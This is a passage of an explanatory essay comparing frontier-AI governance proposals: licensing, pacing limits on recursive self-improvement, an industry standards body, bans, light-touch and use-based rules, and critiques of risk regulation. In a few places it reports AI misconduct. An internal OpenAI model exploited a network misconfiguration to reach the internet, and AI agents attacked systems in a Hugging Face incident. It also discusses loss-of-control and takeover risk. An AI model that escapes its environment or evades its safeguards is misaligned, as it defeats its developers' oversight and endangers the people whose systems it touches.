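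| Embedded evaluators | Independent evaluators work inside the company with access close to an employee's. |
| Speed limit on recursive self-improvement | Developers wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. The authority can extend the wait. |
| Pacing the frontier | The authority can halt the training or deployment of a model that reaches a set level of capability without matching safety and security. |

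In June Anthropic had asked developers to report on the risks of internal use, but it proposed bans only on deployment. The new outline would let officials stop a training run, and it would largely close the gap that Kwon and Casper found in laws that apply only once a model is publicly released. The last principle comes closest to a true burden of proof, because a developer whose model crossed the capability level would have to meet the matching standard or risk an order to stop. How strict that would be depends on where officials set the levels and whether they are required to act or only allowed to.

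The waiting period responds to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI with little or no human involvement. Under a 60-day rule, a laboratory that finished training a model on 1 March could not use it to improve the next generation until 30 April, which would give its researchers time to study the new model's behaviour. Some evidence supports the concern. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

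The wait probably wouldn't delay superintelligence by much. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested the idea in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect was small because research continued with the best AI model already in use, which was only slightly worse than the new one. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but a 60-day wait would add only about a third of a year. The result depends on one simulation of an event that hasn't happened, and it measures only the delay, not what people might learn by examining each AI model before using it.

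Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a weaker version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable, though it may use the model for safety and security work. It also postponed the start of its next model's main training run by at least six weeks, from November to January.

Other critics worry that the remaining principles would be easy to satisfy on paper. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk reports but doesn't see how to specify them so that a determined company can't game them. He notes that Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with California's law, separate from its own safety policy. Anthropic and OpenAI have both let in embedded evaluators, but by his account neither has given them full employee-like access,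 partly to protect its intellectual property.

### An industry-funded standards body

Hassabis proposed a different institution about a month after the Fable 5 withdrawal. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that polices American brokers under government oversight. AI laboratories would fund the new body, and most of its board would be independent technical experts. It would test models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for attempts to get round their own safeguards, and would update the tests every quarter, according to Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* reported that the body could also coordinate a slowdown in development if necessary.

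Under Hassabis's proposal, laboratories would at first voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* quotes him as saying that, once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models "would be required to pass" before deployment in the United States. Because a model that hadn't passed could not go on sale, this second stage would be closer to a licence than Anthropic's June framework, though Amodei's plan, which involves a federal agency with legal powers, sounds tougher. The difficulty is reaching that stage. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US communications regulator, warned in TechCentral that without penalties in voluntary schemes, "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard". Sriram Krishnan, until June a senior White House adviser on AI, said there would be no FDA for AI.

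Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, made the more basic objection that Hassabis has no plan for what to do once the body finds that a model is dangerous (quoted in thezvi, *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*). In the mandatory stage, a failed test would keep the model out of the American market, but the developer could presumably still use it internally.

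The proposals also differ in what they would cover. Hassabis would use scores on a regularly updated set of tests, so a model trained cheaply would count if it performed well enough. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) for covering companies instead of individual models, with spending on AI research as one possible trigger. Training compute becomes a worse guide as methods change, and much of the danger comes from a company's overall conduct, including how it uses models internally and protects its research. A law that covers the company can address all of this before any one model meets a threshold, but it might miss a small developer with a dangerous model. Anthropic's framework would also miss that developer, because it covers only large models from large companies. A law covering companies could require anything from disclosure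 to a licence, so it doesn't commit a government to requiring approval.

### Stopping development

Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) argues for controlling only release. Laboratories would keep experimenting, as drug companies do, but each new model would be thoroughly evaluated before the public could use it. People who want development to stop think this check is in the wrong place, because a frontier model, unlike a drug sitting in a laboratory, may already be writing the code for its successor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported in June that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025, and warned that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of losing control. If control can be lost during development, a test at release would be too late to prevent it.

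In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares the industry to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. He likened Amodei's September plan to slowing to 50, when the driver needs to stop. After the November essay, he revised that speed to 85. He supposes that Claude might go through six more generations between the start of self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Even then, waiting 14 days after each would add only 84 days.

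Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, reached a similar conclusion in November. thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. His position applies the strong form of precaution to development itself, and like the Wingspread statement, it leaves open how much evidence would be enough to resume.

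In the United States the position has reached Congress, where Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes it as a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, and quotes Casar responding to Amodei's essay with a call to outlaw "AI too powerful for humans to control". *Reason* magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026) reports that the bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. As the headline suggests, the magazine objects that the bill would reach systems people already use. A permanent ban also differs from a demand for proof, because a developer with good evidence of safety would still need Congress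 to change the law.

A national ban would not bind other countries, so some supporters want a treaty. In July the AI Futures Project published *Plan A*, a year-by-year scenario running to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls a joint regulatory regime with China its "linchpin", because American officials in the scenario believe China would carry on if the United States slowed down alone. The plan pauses frontier development for a couple of years and includes elaborate measures to prevent cheating. Semafor's *View* said the cooperation the plan assumes was rather like a fairy tale, but pointed out that a pause would not end economic growth, since businesses could spend years putting existing models to use.

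Neither the US nor the Chinese government has shown much interest in slowing down. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump answered Amodei's September essay by saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that President Xi called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but this is far from a shared pause.

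Amodei rejects a pause because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, its benefits are large, and he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that current models are worth studying. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei doesn't explain why he expects to succeed, or how he would recognise failure in time. He also thinks Amodei should say whether he would want a pause that included China. The risk that rival states get ahead is a strong objection to a unilateral halt, but not to an agreement that other countries keep.

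### Where supporters disagree, and what companies stand to gain

| Proposal | What it controls | Who decides | If the evidence is unclear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Licensing (2023) | Release, perhaps also development | A licensing authority | The developer can release the model with restrictions and monitoring |
| Anthropic's framework (June 2026) | Mainly deployment | An agency, perhaps only through the courts | The model can stay on the market if the evaluation was sound |
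| Amodei's five principles (November 2026) | Training, internal use and release | A government authority | The outline doesn't settle it |
| Hassabis's standards body | Release | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | The developer decides at first; later the model must pass |
| *Plan A* | Frontier research | The United States and China | Research has already paused |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Development | Congress | The ban applies whatever tests show |

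Much of this disagreement comes from different estimates of the danger. Soares describes the experts as divided between those who put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 5 percent and those who put it at 50 percent or more. Someone at the lower end can reasonably hope that testing and a few months' delay will reduce the risk to a tolerable level. At the upper end, even an evaluator who catches nine dangerous models out of ten would leave far too much risk, so the same premises can support a complete halt instead of a release test.

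The companies making these proposals also have money at stake. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, 11 days before Amodei published the five principles. A reputation for safety may attract customers and staff, and Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic for its responsible practices. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that nobody outside the company can check the training delay, because only Anthropic knew the original date and decides when the safety work is finished. It also points out that the company kept releasing new products during the autumn.

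A law that slows every company also protects the cautious ones from their rivals. Amodei says coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". TechCentral reported that after the June withdrawal, Anthropic had to negotiate for about two weeks to restore access to its models, and that it said the talks had no rules or protocol. All the large laboratories therefore have reason to prefer a predictable test to a sudden order from Washington. Wheeler warns that a process limited to the companies would solve their problems but give governments an excuse to do little.

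These interests don't explain the whole case. Casar, Häggström and Soares sell no AI models, and they want stricter rules than any of the companies do. The proposed duties would also fall mainly on the largest developers, including Anthropic and Google. The conflict of interest matters more for details such as who pays the evaluators, how much access they get and how dangerous a model must be before anyone can stop it.

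## The case for light-touch rules

Most people who oppose government approval of AI models still want some regulation. One of them is Dean Ball, a policy analyst who helped write the Trump administration's AI strategy in 2025. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model it was withholding from general release because of its hacking ability. Ball responded in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, rejecting both a licensing system and the hands-off policy America had followed with computers and the internet. He agreed that this policy had worked for those technologies but didn't expect a purely hands-off approach to work for AI. He still thought a light touch should be the starting point.

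People favour light-touch rules for different reasons. Some think officials know too little to write good rules yet, or that harm depends on what people do with a model. Others think society can build defences against misuse, or that it can only learn to live with a new technology by using it. Someone can accept one of these arguments and reject the others, and not all of the arguments apply to the same kinds of rule.

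### What officials don't know yet

Ball objects to licensing partly because he finds it hard to imagine one body that could deal with all the risks of frontier AI. A drug regulator judges a product meant to treat particular illnesses, whereas a frontier model may write software, advise patients and plan experiments. Ball also thinks a licensing body would face political pressure from AI companies and anti-AI groups, and would hold too much power over a technology with so many uses.

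Limiting the body's job to catastrophic risks would help, but the body would still need a standard to apply. In *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 essay for his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball described what happens without one. The government had just made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5, and OpenAI had apparently limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request. According to Ball, officials didn't know what a developer would have to do to satisfy them, so he expected them to refuse every request for a broad release. He thought even a standard issued the next day might be irrelevant by September.

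A bad rule can also be hard to remove. Ball told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he worried about locking in a poor arrangement and so bringing about the future everyone wanted to avoid. Rules can also go out of date, as compute thresholds do when algorithms improve.

Supporters of early rules can accept much of this. *Radical Optionality* argues for keeping a government's options open. It starts from the same deep uncertainty but points out that delay also has risks, and it stresses the need to build government capacity. Agencies need time to hire experts and learn to test models, so a government that waits until the right rule is obvious may have nobody able to apply it.

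The scope objection is the weaker part of Ball's case. Anderljung and colleagues wanted to license only activities that could cause large-scale harm, and Anthropic's framework covers just four risks. Ball suggested in June that separate private bodies could handle cyber risks, biological risks and recursive self-improvement, and a government could divide the work among public agencies the same way. The lack of a standard is more serious, because extra agencies don't help if none knows what a safe model looks like, but the developer doesn't know either. Ball concludes that officials shouldn't dictate the safeguards, while someone who favours precaution would conclude that the developer shouldn't release the model yet.

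### Regulating uses instead of models

A different argument would hold even if officials were well informed. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, argue that a general-purpose model is the wrong thing to regulate. The same model can raise different concerns depending on its use. These include discrimination when it screens job applicants, unsuitable content when it writes children's stories, invented facts and breaches of client confidentiality when it drafts legal documents, and security flaws when it writes computer code.

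A rule for the model itself cannot account for these differences. According to Wang and colleagues, the only features that all uses share tend to be technical, such as the model's size and the computing power behind it, and these are poor guides to most harms. They call the resulting rules "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". They recommend regulating uses and their effects, relying sparingly on technical measures, and looking at the whole chain of events that leads to a harm. Sector regulators have already applied their own laws to narrower AI systems in employment, credit, housing and public benefits.

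*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives a practical reason for the same approach. Whether an ability is harmful often depends on context that the model doesn't have. In the paper's example, a criminal uses AI to find an employee's personal details on social media, write the employee a convincing email and exploit the account the employee then exposes. The model that writes the email has no information showing whether it is for marketing or fraud. A developer could train the model to refuse all such requests, but that would also block honest customers. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work better, and they also work against messages written by people.

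Use-based rules can be crude too. Narayanan and Kapoor warn against labelling a whole field such as insurance "high-risk", because an insurer may use AI both to decide who gets benefits and to read scanned forms. A law that treats both uses alike would burden the harmless reading of forms without improving the riskier decisions about benefits.

The usual precautionary reply is that a government can regulate both the model and its uses, and that rules on use don't remove the need to check the model itself. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, compares this to aviation, where the American regulator approves a new aircraft before it flies and there are also rules for pilots, maintenance, passengers and landing sites.

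Regulation by use is harder to apply when an AI model has no customer. Lorica (2026) reports in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* that in September an internal OpenAI model exploited a mistake in a network's settings and gained limited access to the internet. No bank, hospital or employer was using the model, so no sector regulator would have been watching it. Although Lorica normally prefers existing laws for each industry and thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely, he supports security requirements for training, reports of serious incidents involving internal models, and independent testing of those models.

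Regulation by use therefore seems right for hiring, lending and most other everyday applications, where the harm is familiar and a regulator already exists. It offers much less protection against a model escaping its developer's control or a thief stealing the weights. Wang and colleagues recommend looking at the whole chain of risk, which might cover some of these cases, but the rules would then extend well beyond use.

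### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor have also developed the most complete alternative to controlling models, which they call resilience. They think AI may change society as much as electricity did, but slowly, because companies and institutions take years to reorganise around a new technology. In a 2026 interview, Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expected this to take decades. On this view, governments have time to strengthen the systems that AI might damage.

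Resilience is the capacity of a system to deal with harm and keep working. Narayanan and Kapoor take the idea from Marchant and Stevens, who contrasted it with risk analysis and precaution, which operate before harm, and with liability, which operates afterwards. Resilience combines action before and after harm, since people prepare in advance so that they can limit the damage later. A hospital that keeps offline copies of its records, for example, can recover from a cyberattack without knowing whether a person or an AI system planned it.

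Narayanan and Kapoor sort the possible policies into four groups:

- **Strengthening society in general**, including the free press and fair labour markets.
- **Building knowledge and capacity**, through research on AI risks, transparency rules and technical staff in government.
- **Preparing specific defences**, such as early warning systems, reports of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers and help for defenders who want to use AI.
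- **Spreading AI and control over it**, through competition, openly released models and several regulators instead of one.

They expect the first three groups to help however AI develops. The fourth is a gamble, and they admit that open models and wider access could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing these policies cautiously for now, while making governments readier to change course.

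"AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, classes licences for building or distributing powerful models as "nonproliferation", or policies that limit who can obtain dangerous abilities. It argues that these policies are brittle. Knowledge of how to build models is already widespread, training keeps getting cheaper, and criminals can ignore licensing rules. If most companies depended on a few approved models, a flaw in one of them could expose them all, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Restrictions could also leave defenders worse off, because they use the models too. Google, for instance, has used language models to improve "fuzzing", a way of finding bugs by feeding a program unexpected inputs.

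They apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. An attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders and governments can track dangerous materials. These measures would also stop someone who learned the method from a textbook.

In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor refined the argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson (2026) had asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* whether AI is a normal technology, and concluded that its risks make it abnormal enough to justify extraordinary government action. Narayanan and Kapoor described three features that make an intervention extraordinary: it restricts people because of harm that hasn't happened yet, burdens people who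 aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They argue that the more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification must be.

A licence created by Congress would have the first two features but not the third. The Commerce Department's sudden order to withdraw Fable 5, a few weeks after the essay appeared, arguably had all three. Narayanan and Kapoor place voluntary testing before release low on the scale, and say it could give defenders more time if done well. They also accept that limiting access to the best models might help in the short run, and that schools, hospitals and power grids face real danger during the transition. But they estimate that openly available models are only months behind the frontier, so restricting access can't replace better defences.

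Their opponents can reply that defenders could use those months to fix vulnerable software. Ball's first essay on Mythos, Hyperdimensional's *New Sages Unrivalled*, reported that the model had found thousands of software vulnerabilities, most of them still unfixed. Anthropic's researchers expected AI to favour defenders eventually, but Ball feared a long and brutal period before then. If hospitals need six months to repair their systems, holding a model back for that long is very valuable, even if a rival then releases something similar.

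Governments and companies may also be building resilience too slowly. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks, and they named the speed of adoption as a key measure to watch. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, finds that AI is rapidly becoming integral to America's critical infrastructure, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. This counts against the expectation of a slow transition, but it is also a reason to spend more on resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor say governments have neglected resilience because it needs money and cooperation from many agencies, while restricting a few companies is easier.

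Open models make it harder to change course later if AI proves more dangerous than Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Governments could stop further releases, but the models already released would remain available, as Just Security, a site on law and security policy, pointed out after the Mythos announcement.

Resilience is least convincing as a defense against loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system acts against its developer's or user's intentions with disastrous results, a speculative risk. They argue that people would trust a system with important tasks only after it had behaved well in minor ones. People would soon stop using a shopping robot that stole paperclips because someone had told it to hurry. But nobody had chosen to trust the AI agents in the Hugging Face incident with the systems they attacked, so making them earn trust gradually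 couldn't have prevented the incident.

### Learning from harm

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, a report for the think tank AEI, Howell (2024) says that some harm is inevitable while society learns about generative AI. Risk management assumes that a company can list what might go wrong and reduce the chance of it. Howell thinks this worked for older software, which followed precise rules, but not for systems that adapt continually and interact with unpredictable human institutions, because developers can't prevent outcomes that nobody can foresee.

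Howell therefore wants rules for particular uses and good ways to compensate people when something goes wrong. Insurance could be one way to do this. Suppose an AI tax adviser misreads a new allowance and 5,000 customers overpay by $400 each. An insurer can repay the $2 million total, and the company can correct the error before the next tax year. A long approval process might not have caught the mistake, and it would have delayed a useful service for the other customers.

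Anthropic released Fable 5 with very strict safeguards, which Ball thought excessive in places but probably prudent as a first step. In his view, data from large numbers of real users would have let the company relax the unnecessary ones without making the model less safe. He also thinks society discovers the best uses of a general technology only by distributing it widely, and that bad outcomes are more likely if a few powerful organisations have it to themselves.

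Supporters of precaution reply that some mistakes would do too much harm before anyone could learn from them. Customers can recover from a tax error, but an engineered virus might kill thousands of people before anyone learned anything useful. Developers can also learn from a limited release. Anthropic first gave Mythos to companies such as JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Microsoft so that they could find and repair weaknesses in important software. Developers learn less this way than from a public release, because a few large companies use a model in fewer ways than the public does, but mistakes are easier to contain.

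Howell's own premise that the outcomes are highly uncertain makes insurance hard to price. Lorica finds compulsory insurance interesting but doesn't see how the market would work until someone can price risks with so little history. Howell's argument for insurance is persuasive for frequent harms of limited size, because insurers soon gain experience of those. It is little help with a rare catastrophe that could bankrupt both the insurer and the developer.

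### The Action Plan and Ball's 2025 bill

America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, is the main federal statement of the light-touch position. The plan treats rapid development as a national priority and proposes no licence for frontier models. It directs agencies to remove rules that hinder AI and to consider a state's AI regulations when they decide where to send AI-related funding, though it also says the federal government shouldn't interfere with prudent state laws. It also assigns the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate frontier models for national-security risks, and calls for stronger screening of synthetic DNA orders. The model evaluations and DNA screening fit Narayanan and Kapoor's strategy well.

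Ball, who co-wrote the plan as a White House adviser, says cyber risk featured prominently in it. Some in the administration disagreed, and he recalls a leaked draft of a later executive order that dismissed catastrophic AI risk as a "purely speculative suspicion". Those who disagreed, he writes, saw modest state transparency laws as a bigger threat than the catastrophes those laws were meant to prevent. Their view is much closer to laissez-faire than to Ball's position.

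After leaving the government, Ball worked out his preferred rules as a bill, which he presented in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* in late 2025. His Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act had four main provisions:

1. Courts would keep applying the common law, which judges develop case by case, to harm from AI.
2. Companies that spent above a set amount each year on AI research and development would have to disclose how they test for severe risks and reduce them.
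3. Companies with widely used language models would have to publish a "model specification", which describes how they want the model to behave, and explain any changes they make for children.
4. For three years, states could not pass laws aimed at AI developers on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure or mental health.

The first provision would create no new right to sue. Ball pointed out that a US statute shields internet companies from many claims over what their users post, and that AI developers have traditionally had no equivalent protection. This doesn't settle how well lawsuits restrain developers, but without them an injured person would gain little from the bill.

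The two disclosure duties have different thresholds because they are meant for different companies. Character.AI, which makes popular companion chatbots, probably has enough users to need a model specification but spends too little on research to count as a frontier developer. Safe Superintelligence spends heavily on research but plans to release nothing until it reaches superintelligence, so the public has an interest in its safety plans even though there is no product to describe.

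If a chatbot responded badly to a teenager who talked about self-harm, the family could sue under ordinary law. Under the bill, the company would already have had to publish how it intends the chatbot to behave and how that behaviour changes for children. A state could restrict how local therapists use the chatbot, but it could not pass a new mental-health law directed at the developer until the three years were over.

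If a model might help someone build a weapon, the bill would only require the developer to publish its approach to testing and mitigation. Nobody could stop the release, however bad the test results were. Ball defended this in 2025 by saying that detailed government rules would probably cause more problems than they solved. He acknowledged real evidence that frontier models could help with cyberattacks and synthetic biology, and thought the risk deserved "modest policy action".

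The limit on state laws is the easiest part of Ball's bill to criticise. Ball called the limit a learning period, in which the country could think calmly about larger questions. But governments also learn by trying different rules. Illinois took California's disclosure law and added a yearly audit, so other states can compare the two versions. If Congress had passed the bill at once, it would probably have blocked the disclosure duties in both New York and Illinois until late 2028.

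### How far Ball moved after Mythos

Within months of proposing the bill, Ball wanted more than disclosure. In April 2026 he called for a national version of the California and New York laws, federal money for testing models, and a network of private organisations to check developers' claims. He named METR and Apollo Research, which already evaluate frontier models, as early examples. By June he had added a possible penalty for companies that failed the check.

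| | Late 2025 | April 2026 | June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure | A federal duty for large developers | A national version of state laws | The same |
| Outside checks | None in the bill's main provisions | Government tests for national-security risks, and private verification | Audits by private bodies that the government certifies |
| Power to exclude a developer | None | None | Possible, if the government makes certification compulsory |

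Ball argued that private auditors could pay staff more than government agencies do, buy computing power quickly and invent new methods, such as continuous AI-assisted audits. Other countries might also trust them more than an American government agency. The state would license the auditors, as it does in accounting, and could then choose how strongly to push developers to use them. It could require the largest companies to be certified, buy only from certified developers, or give certified developers some protection from lawsuits. Even if certification were voluntary, he expected insurers and big corporate customers to avoid an uncertified laboratory.

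A compulsory certificate would in effect license the company rather than each model, so a certified developer could release a new model without asking first. This follows from Ball and Ramakrishnan's earlier case for regulating companies instead of models. Ball added in June that future models might change daily or differ for every user, which would make it very hard for an official to approve a fixed version.

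At first, auditors would mostly check whether a company had followed its own safety framework. Ball accepts this as a fair criticism. He answers that the companies are currently best placed to write such standards, that time is short, and that auditors working inside the laboratories could eventually develop better ones. Until they did, the certificate would have the same weakness as the Illinois audit. Ball wrote that a discussion draft by two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, contained a plan very close to his.

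Ball wrote the June essay after announcing that he would join OpenAI but before he started, and said it did not represent the company's views. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported on 18 June that he would lead a new team working on the company's frontier policy and internal governance, and the Foundation for American Innovation, his previous employer, gave his start date as 6 July. He had been proposing private oversight for about 18 months, so the idea did not come from the job. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signalled support for something similar, and a certificate that limited their liability would be worth a lot to them. If the government offered that protection before auditors had developed stricter standards, injured people could lose some of their power to sue a company that had shown only that it kept its own promises.

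## The argument that light-touch risk frameworks leave harms unaddressed

Some legal scholars object to light-touch rules mainly because of injuries that already happen, such as a faulty program rejecting a qualified job applicant, rather than possible catastrophes. They also worry about injured people who have nobody to claim against. Kaminski gives the fullest version of this argument. She compared five laws, bills and guidelines: the EU's data protection law (the GDPR), the draft EU AI Act, the proposed federal Algorithmic Accountability Act, a Washington State bill on government use of AI, and NIST's risk management framework. All five depended heavily on an "impact assessment", in which the organisation that builds or uses an AI system examines the risks itself and tries to reduce them. Kaminski called the result risk regulation "lite".

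None of the five dealt mainly with frontier models, and California, New York and Illinois passed their laws later. Much of her argument still applies to those laws, because they also let developers assess their own risks.

### How law turns a harm into a risk

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors treated her death as a harm caused by one person and charged the car's backup driver, who had been streaming a video, with negligent homicide. The driver eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment. Safety investigators looked at the whole system and found that Uber had cut each car's crew from two people to one without shortening shifts, and had disabled Volvo's own automatic brakes. Volvo's tests showed that the brakes would have prevented the crash 17 times out of 20.

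Kaminski thinks the investigators' account is in many ways the more accurate one, but she argues that calling a harm a risk is already a policy choice. People take risks to gain some benefit, whereas they simply try to avoid dangers. A regulator who describes pedestrian deaths as a risk of self-driving cars has tacitly accepted that the cars will be on the road and that some people will die.

The word "risk" also directs attention to totals. Suppose self-driving cars cut annual road deaths in the United States from 38,000 to 20,000. A regulator would rightly count this as a great success. But some of the 20,000 would have survived with human drivers, and their families could not learn from the total who was at fault. Regulators have also tended to set acceptable risk for an average person, typically an adult white man, so a rule that protects him well can protect other people badly. Formal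 risk calculations tend to leave out losses that nobody can measure.

### What risk regulation tends to miss

Kaminski calls the recurring problems of risk regulation "policy baggage", because lawmakers who borrow it from fields such as environmental law also import its old problems. The most basic is a habit of fixing a technology without asking whether anyone should use it, which the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin calls "techno-correctionist". One of Kaminski's examples is NarxCare, a program that searches prescription records and, in at least eight states, scores each patient's risk of an overdose. It can wrongly flag cancer patients, who often need several specialists, as people shopping for opioids. Doctors then have a reason to refuse them pain treatment, since the police use the same databases to look for overprescribing. Kaminski writes that few people seriously propose ending such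 programs, even though they might not work.

A company can decide against using a system, as Amazon did when it dropped an experimental recruitment program after finding that the program marked down résumés containing the word "women's". NIST's framework lists shutting a system down as one possible outcome of an assessment, but leaves the decision to the company. The EU's law bans some uses outright, so this criticism applies less to it than to the American state laws, which cover how a developer manages a dangerous model but not whether it should build one.

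Some recent evidence suggests that American officials do start by expecting AI to be adopted. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) analysed reports from the 18 state AI committees that had published one. The reports gave more attention to benefits than to risks across economic sectors, and their discussions of risk were often cursory. They also tended to treat each risk separately, while researchers stress how technical faults and social conditions combine. These findings support Kaminski only indirectly. A committee may stress the benefits because it thinks they are larger, and its report is not a law.

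Light-touch frameworks are also weak on harms that are hard to measure. An engineer can count crashes, wrong doses of medicine and identity thefts, but not a loss of dignity. Officials may then settle for whatever they can count. Large American health systems used a program that chose patients for extra care by estimating their needs from what their treatment had cost. Black patients' treatment cost about $1,800 a year less than that of white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because of unequal access to care. As a result, the program identified less than half as many Black patients as it otherwise would have. California's definition of catastrophic risk also favours losses that officials can count, so it would not cover unhealthy dependence on a model, even if a million people were affected.

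Regulators sometimes present a political decision as a scientific number, which the legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls the "science charade". When they had to judge from animal studies how much of a carcinogen people could safely eat, they converted the results using a factor of 100. They had chosen this figure largely by intuition, although it looked scientific.

Fairness in AI raises the same difficulty. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs, and a program applies identical criteria and selects 100 of the men and 60 of the women. This may satisfy someone who thinks fairness means treating everyone alike, but not someone who thinks the law should correct existing disadvantages, and no test of the software can settle the disagreement. The draft EU AI Act nevertheless required developers to test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds", and it left private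 standards bodies to work out many of the details. The EU's code of practice for frontier models has a similar problem, since each developer decides how much systemic risk it will accept, which is a judgement about how much danger the public should have to bear.

Risk regulation also rarely compensates anyone. In 2024 New York City launched a chatbot to advise local businesses. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* reports that the chatbot told owners they could take a share of workers' tips and serve cheese that a rat had nibbled. Nobody at City Hall had written those answers, so it wasn't clear who was legally responsible. Three researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain) suggest borrowing from medieval English law on animals, which looked at how dangerous an animal was and whether it had an owner. Under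 their approach, the city should compensate anyone its chatbot misleads, because it owns the chatbot. An open model that thousands of developers have copied and altered is more like a fox, which people largely tolerate but which has no owner to pay for the damage it does.

The frontier laws don't fill this gap because officials enforce them, so an injured person still has to rely on ordinary law. Kaminski admits that ordinary law will often fail because the cause is hard to prove and many injuries are small or not physical, which are the same reasons that make regulation attractive. A right to contest an automated decision, which the GDPR and the Washington bill both included, avoids part of the difficulty, since a rejected applicant can ask for a new decision without proving who caused the mistake.

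Lawsuits matter for another reason, which is that they bring new information into the law. A court hears about an injury that the regulator never expected, and its ruling can become part of the next version of the rules. Without this feedback, regulation can go stale. Kaminski and others have proposed "adaptive" systems that revise the rules as officials learn, but she warns that these can lead to capture, where an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the rules serve the industry. The GDPR, for example, leaves companies to interpret broad terms such as "fairness", and they may choose meanings that suit them. Frontier AI seems especially exposed to this, because a regulator has to learn about the most capable models from the few companies that own them. (Howell's AEI report started from similar doubts about predicting AI harms and concluded that governments should regulate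 less in advance.)

### Four models of risk regulation

People who argue about AI risk assessments often want different things from them. Kaminski traces the confusion to four older models of risk regulation, and notes that legislators often mix these models without saying which they mean.

| Model | Where it comes from | How it works | Closest match in frontier law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quantitative risk assessment | US federal agencies, from the 1960s to the 1980s | Officials measure a harm and usually compare the cost of reducing it with the benefit | None |
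| Democratic oversight | The US National Environmental Policy Act | The public sees an assessment before a project starts and can object | Published safety frameworks, in part |
| Enforcement by risk | Britain's Hampton Report of 2005 | A central regulator scores firms or activities and sends its inspectors to the riskiest | The EU's extra duties for models with systemic risk |
| Company risk management | Corporate practice, and NIST's frameworks | A company repeatedly looks for risks and reduces them, mostly in private | The laws of California, New York and Illinois, and much of the EU's code of practice |

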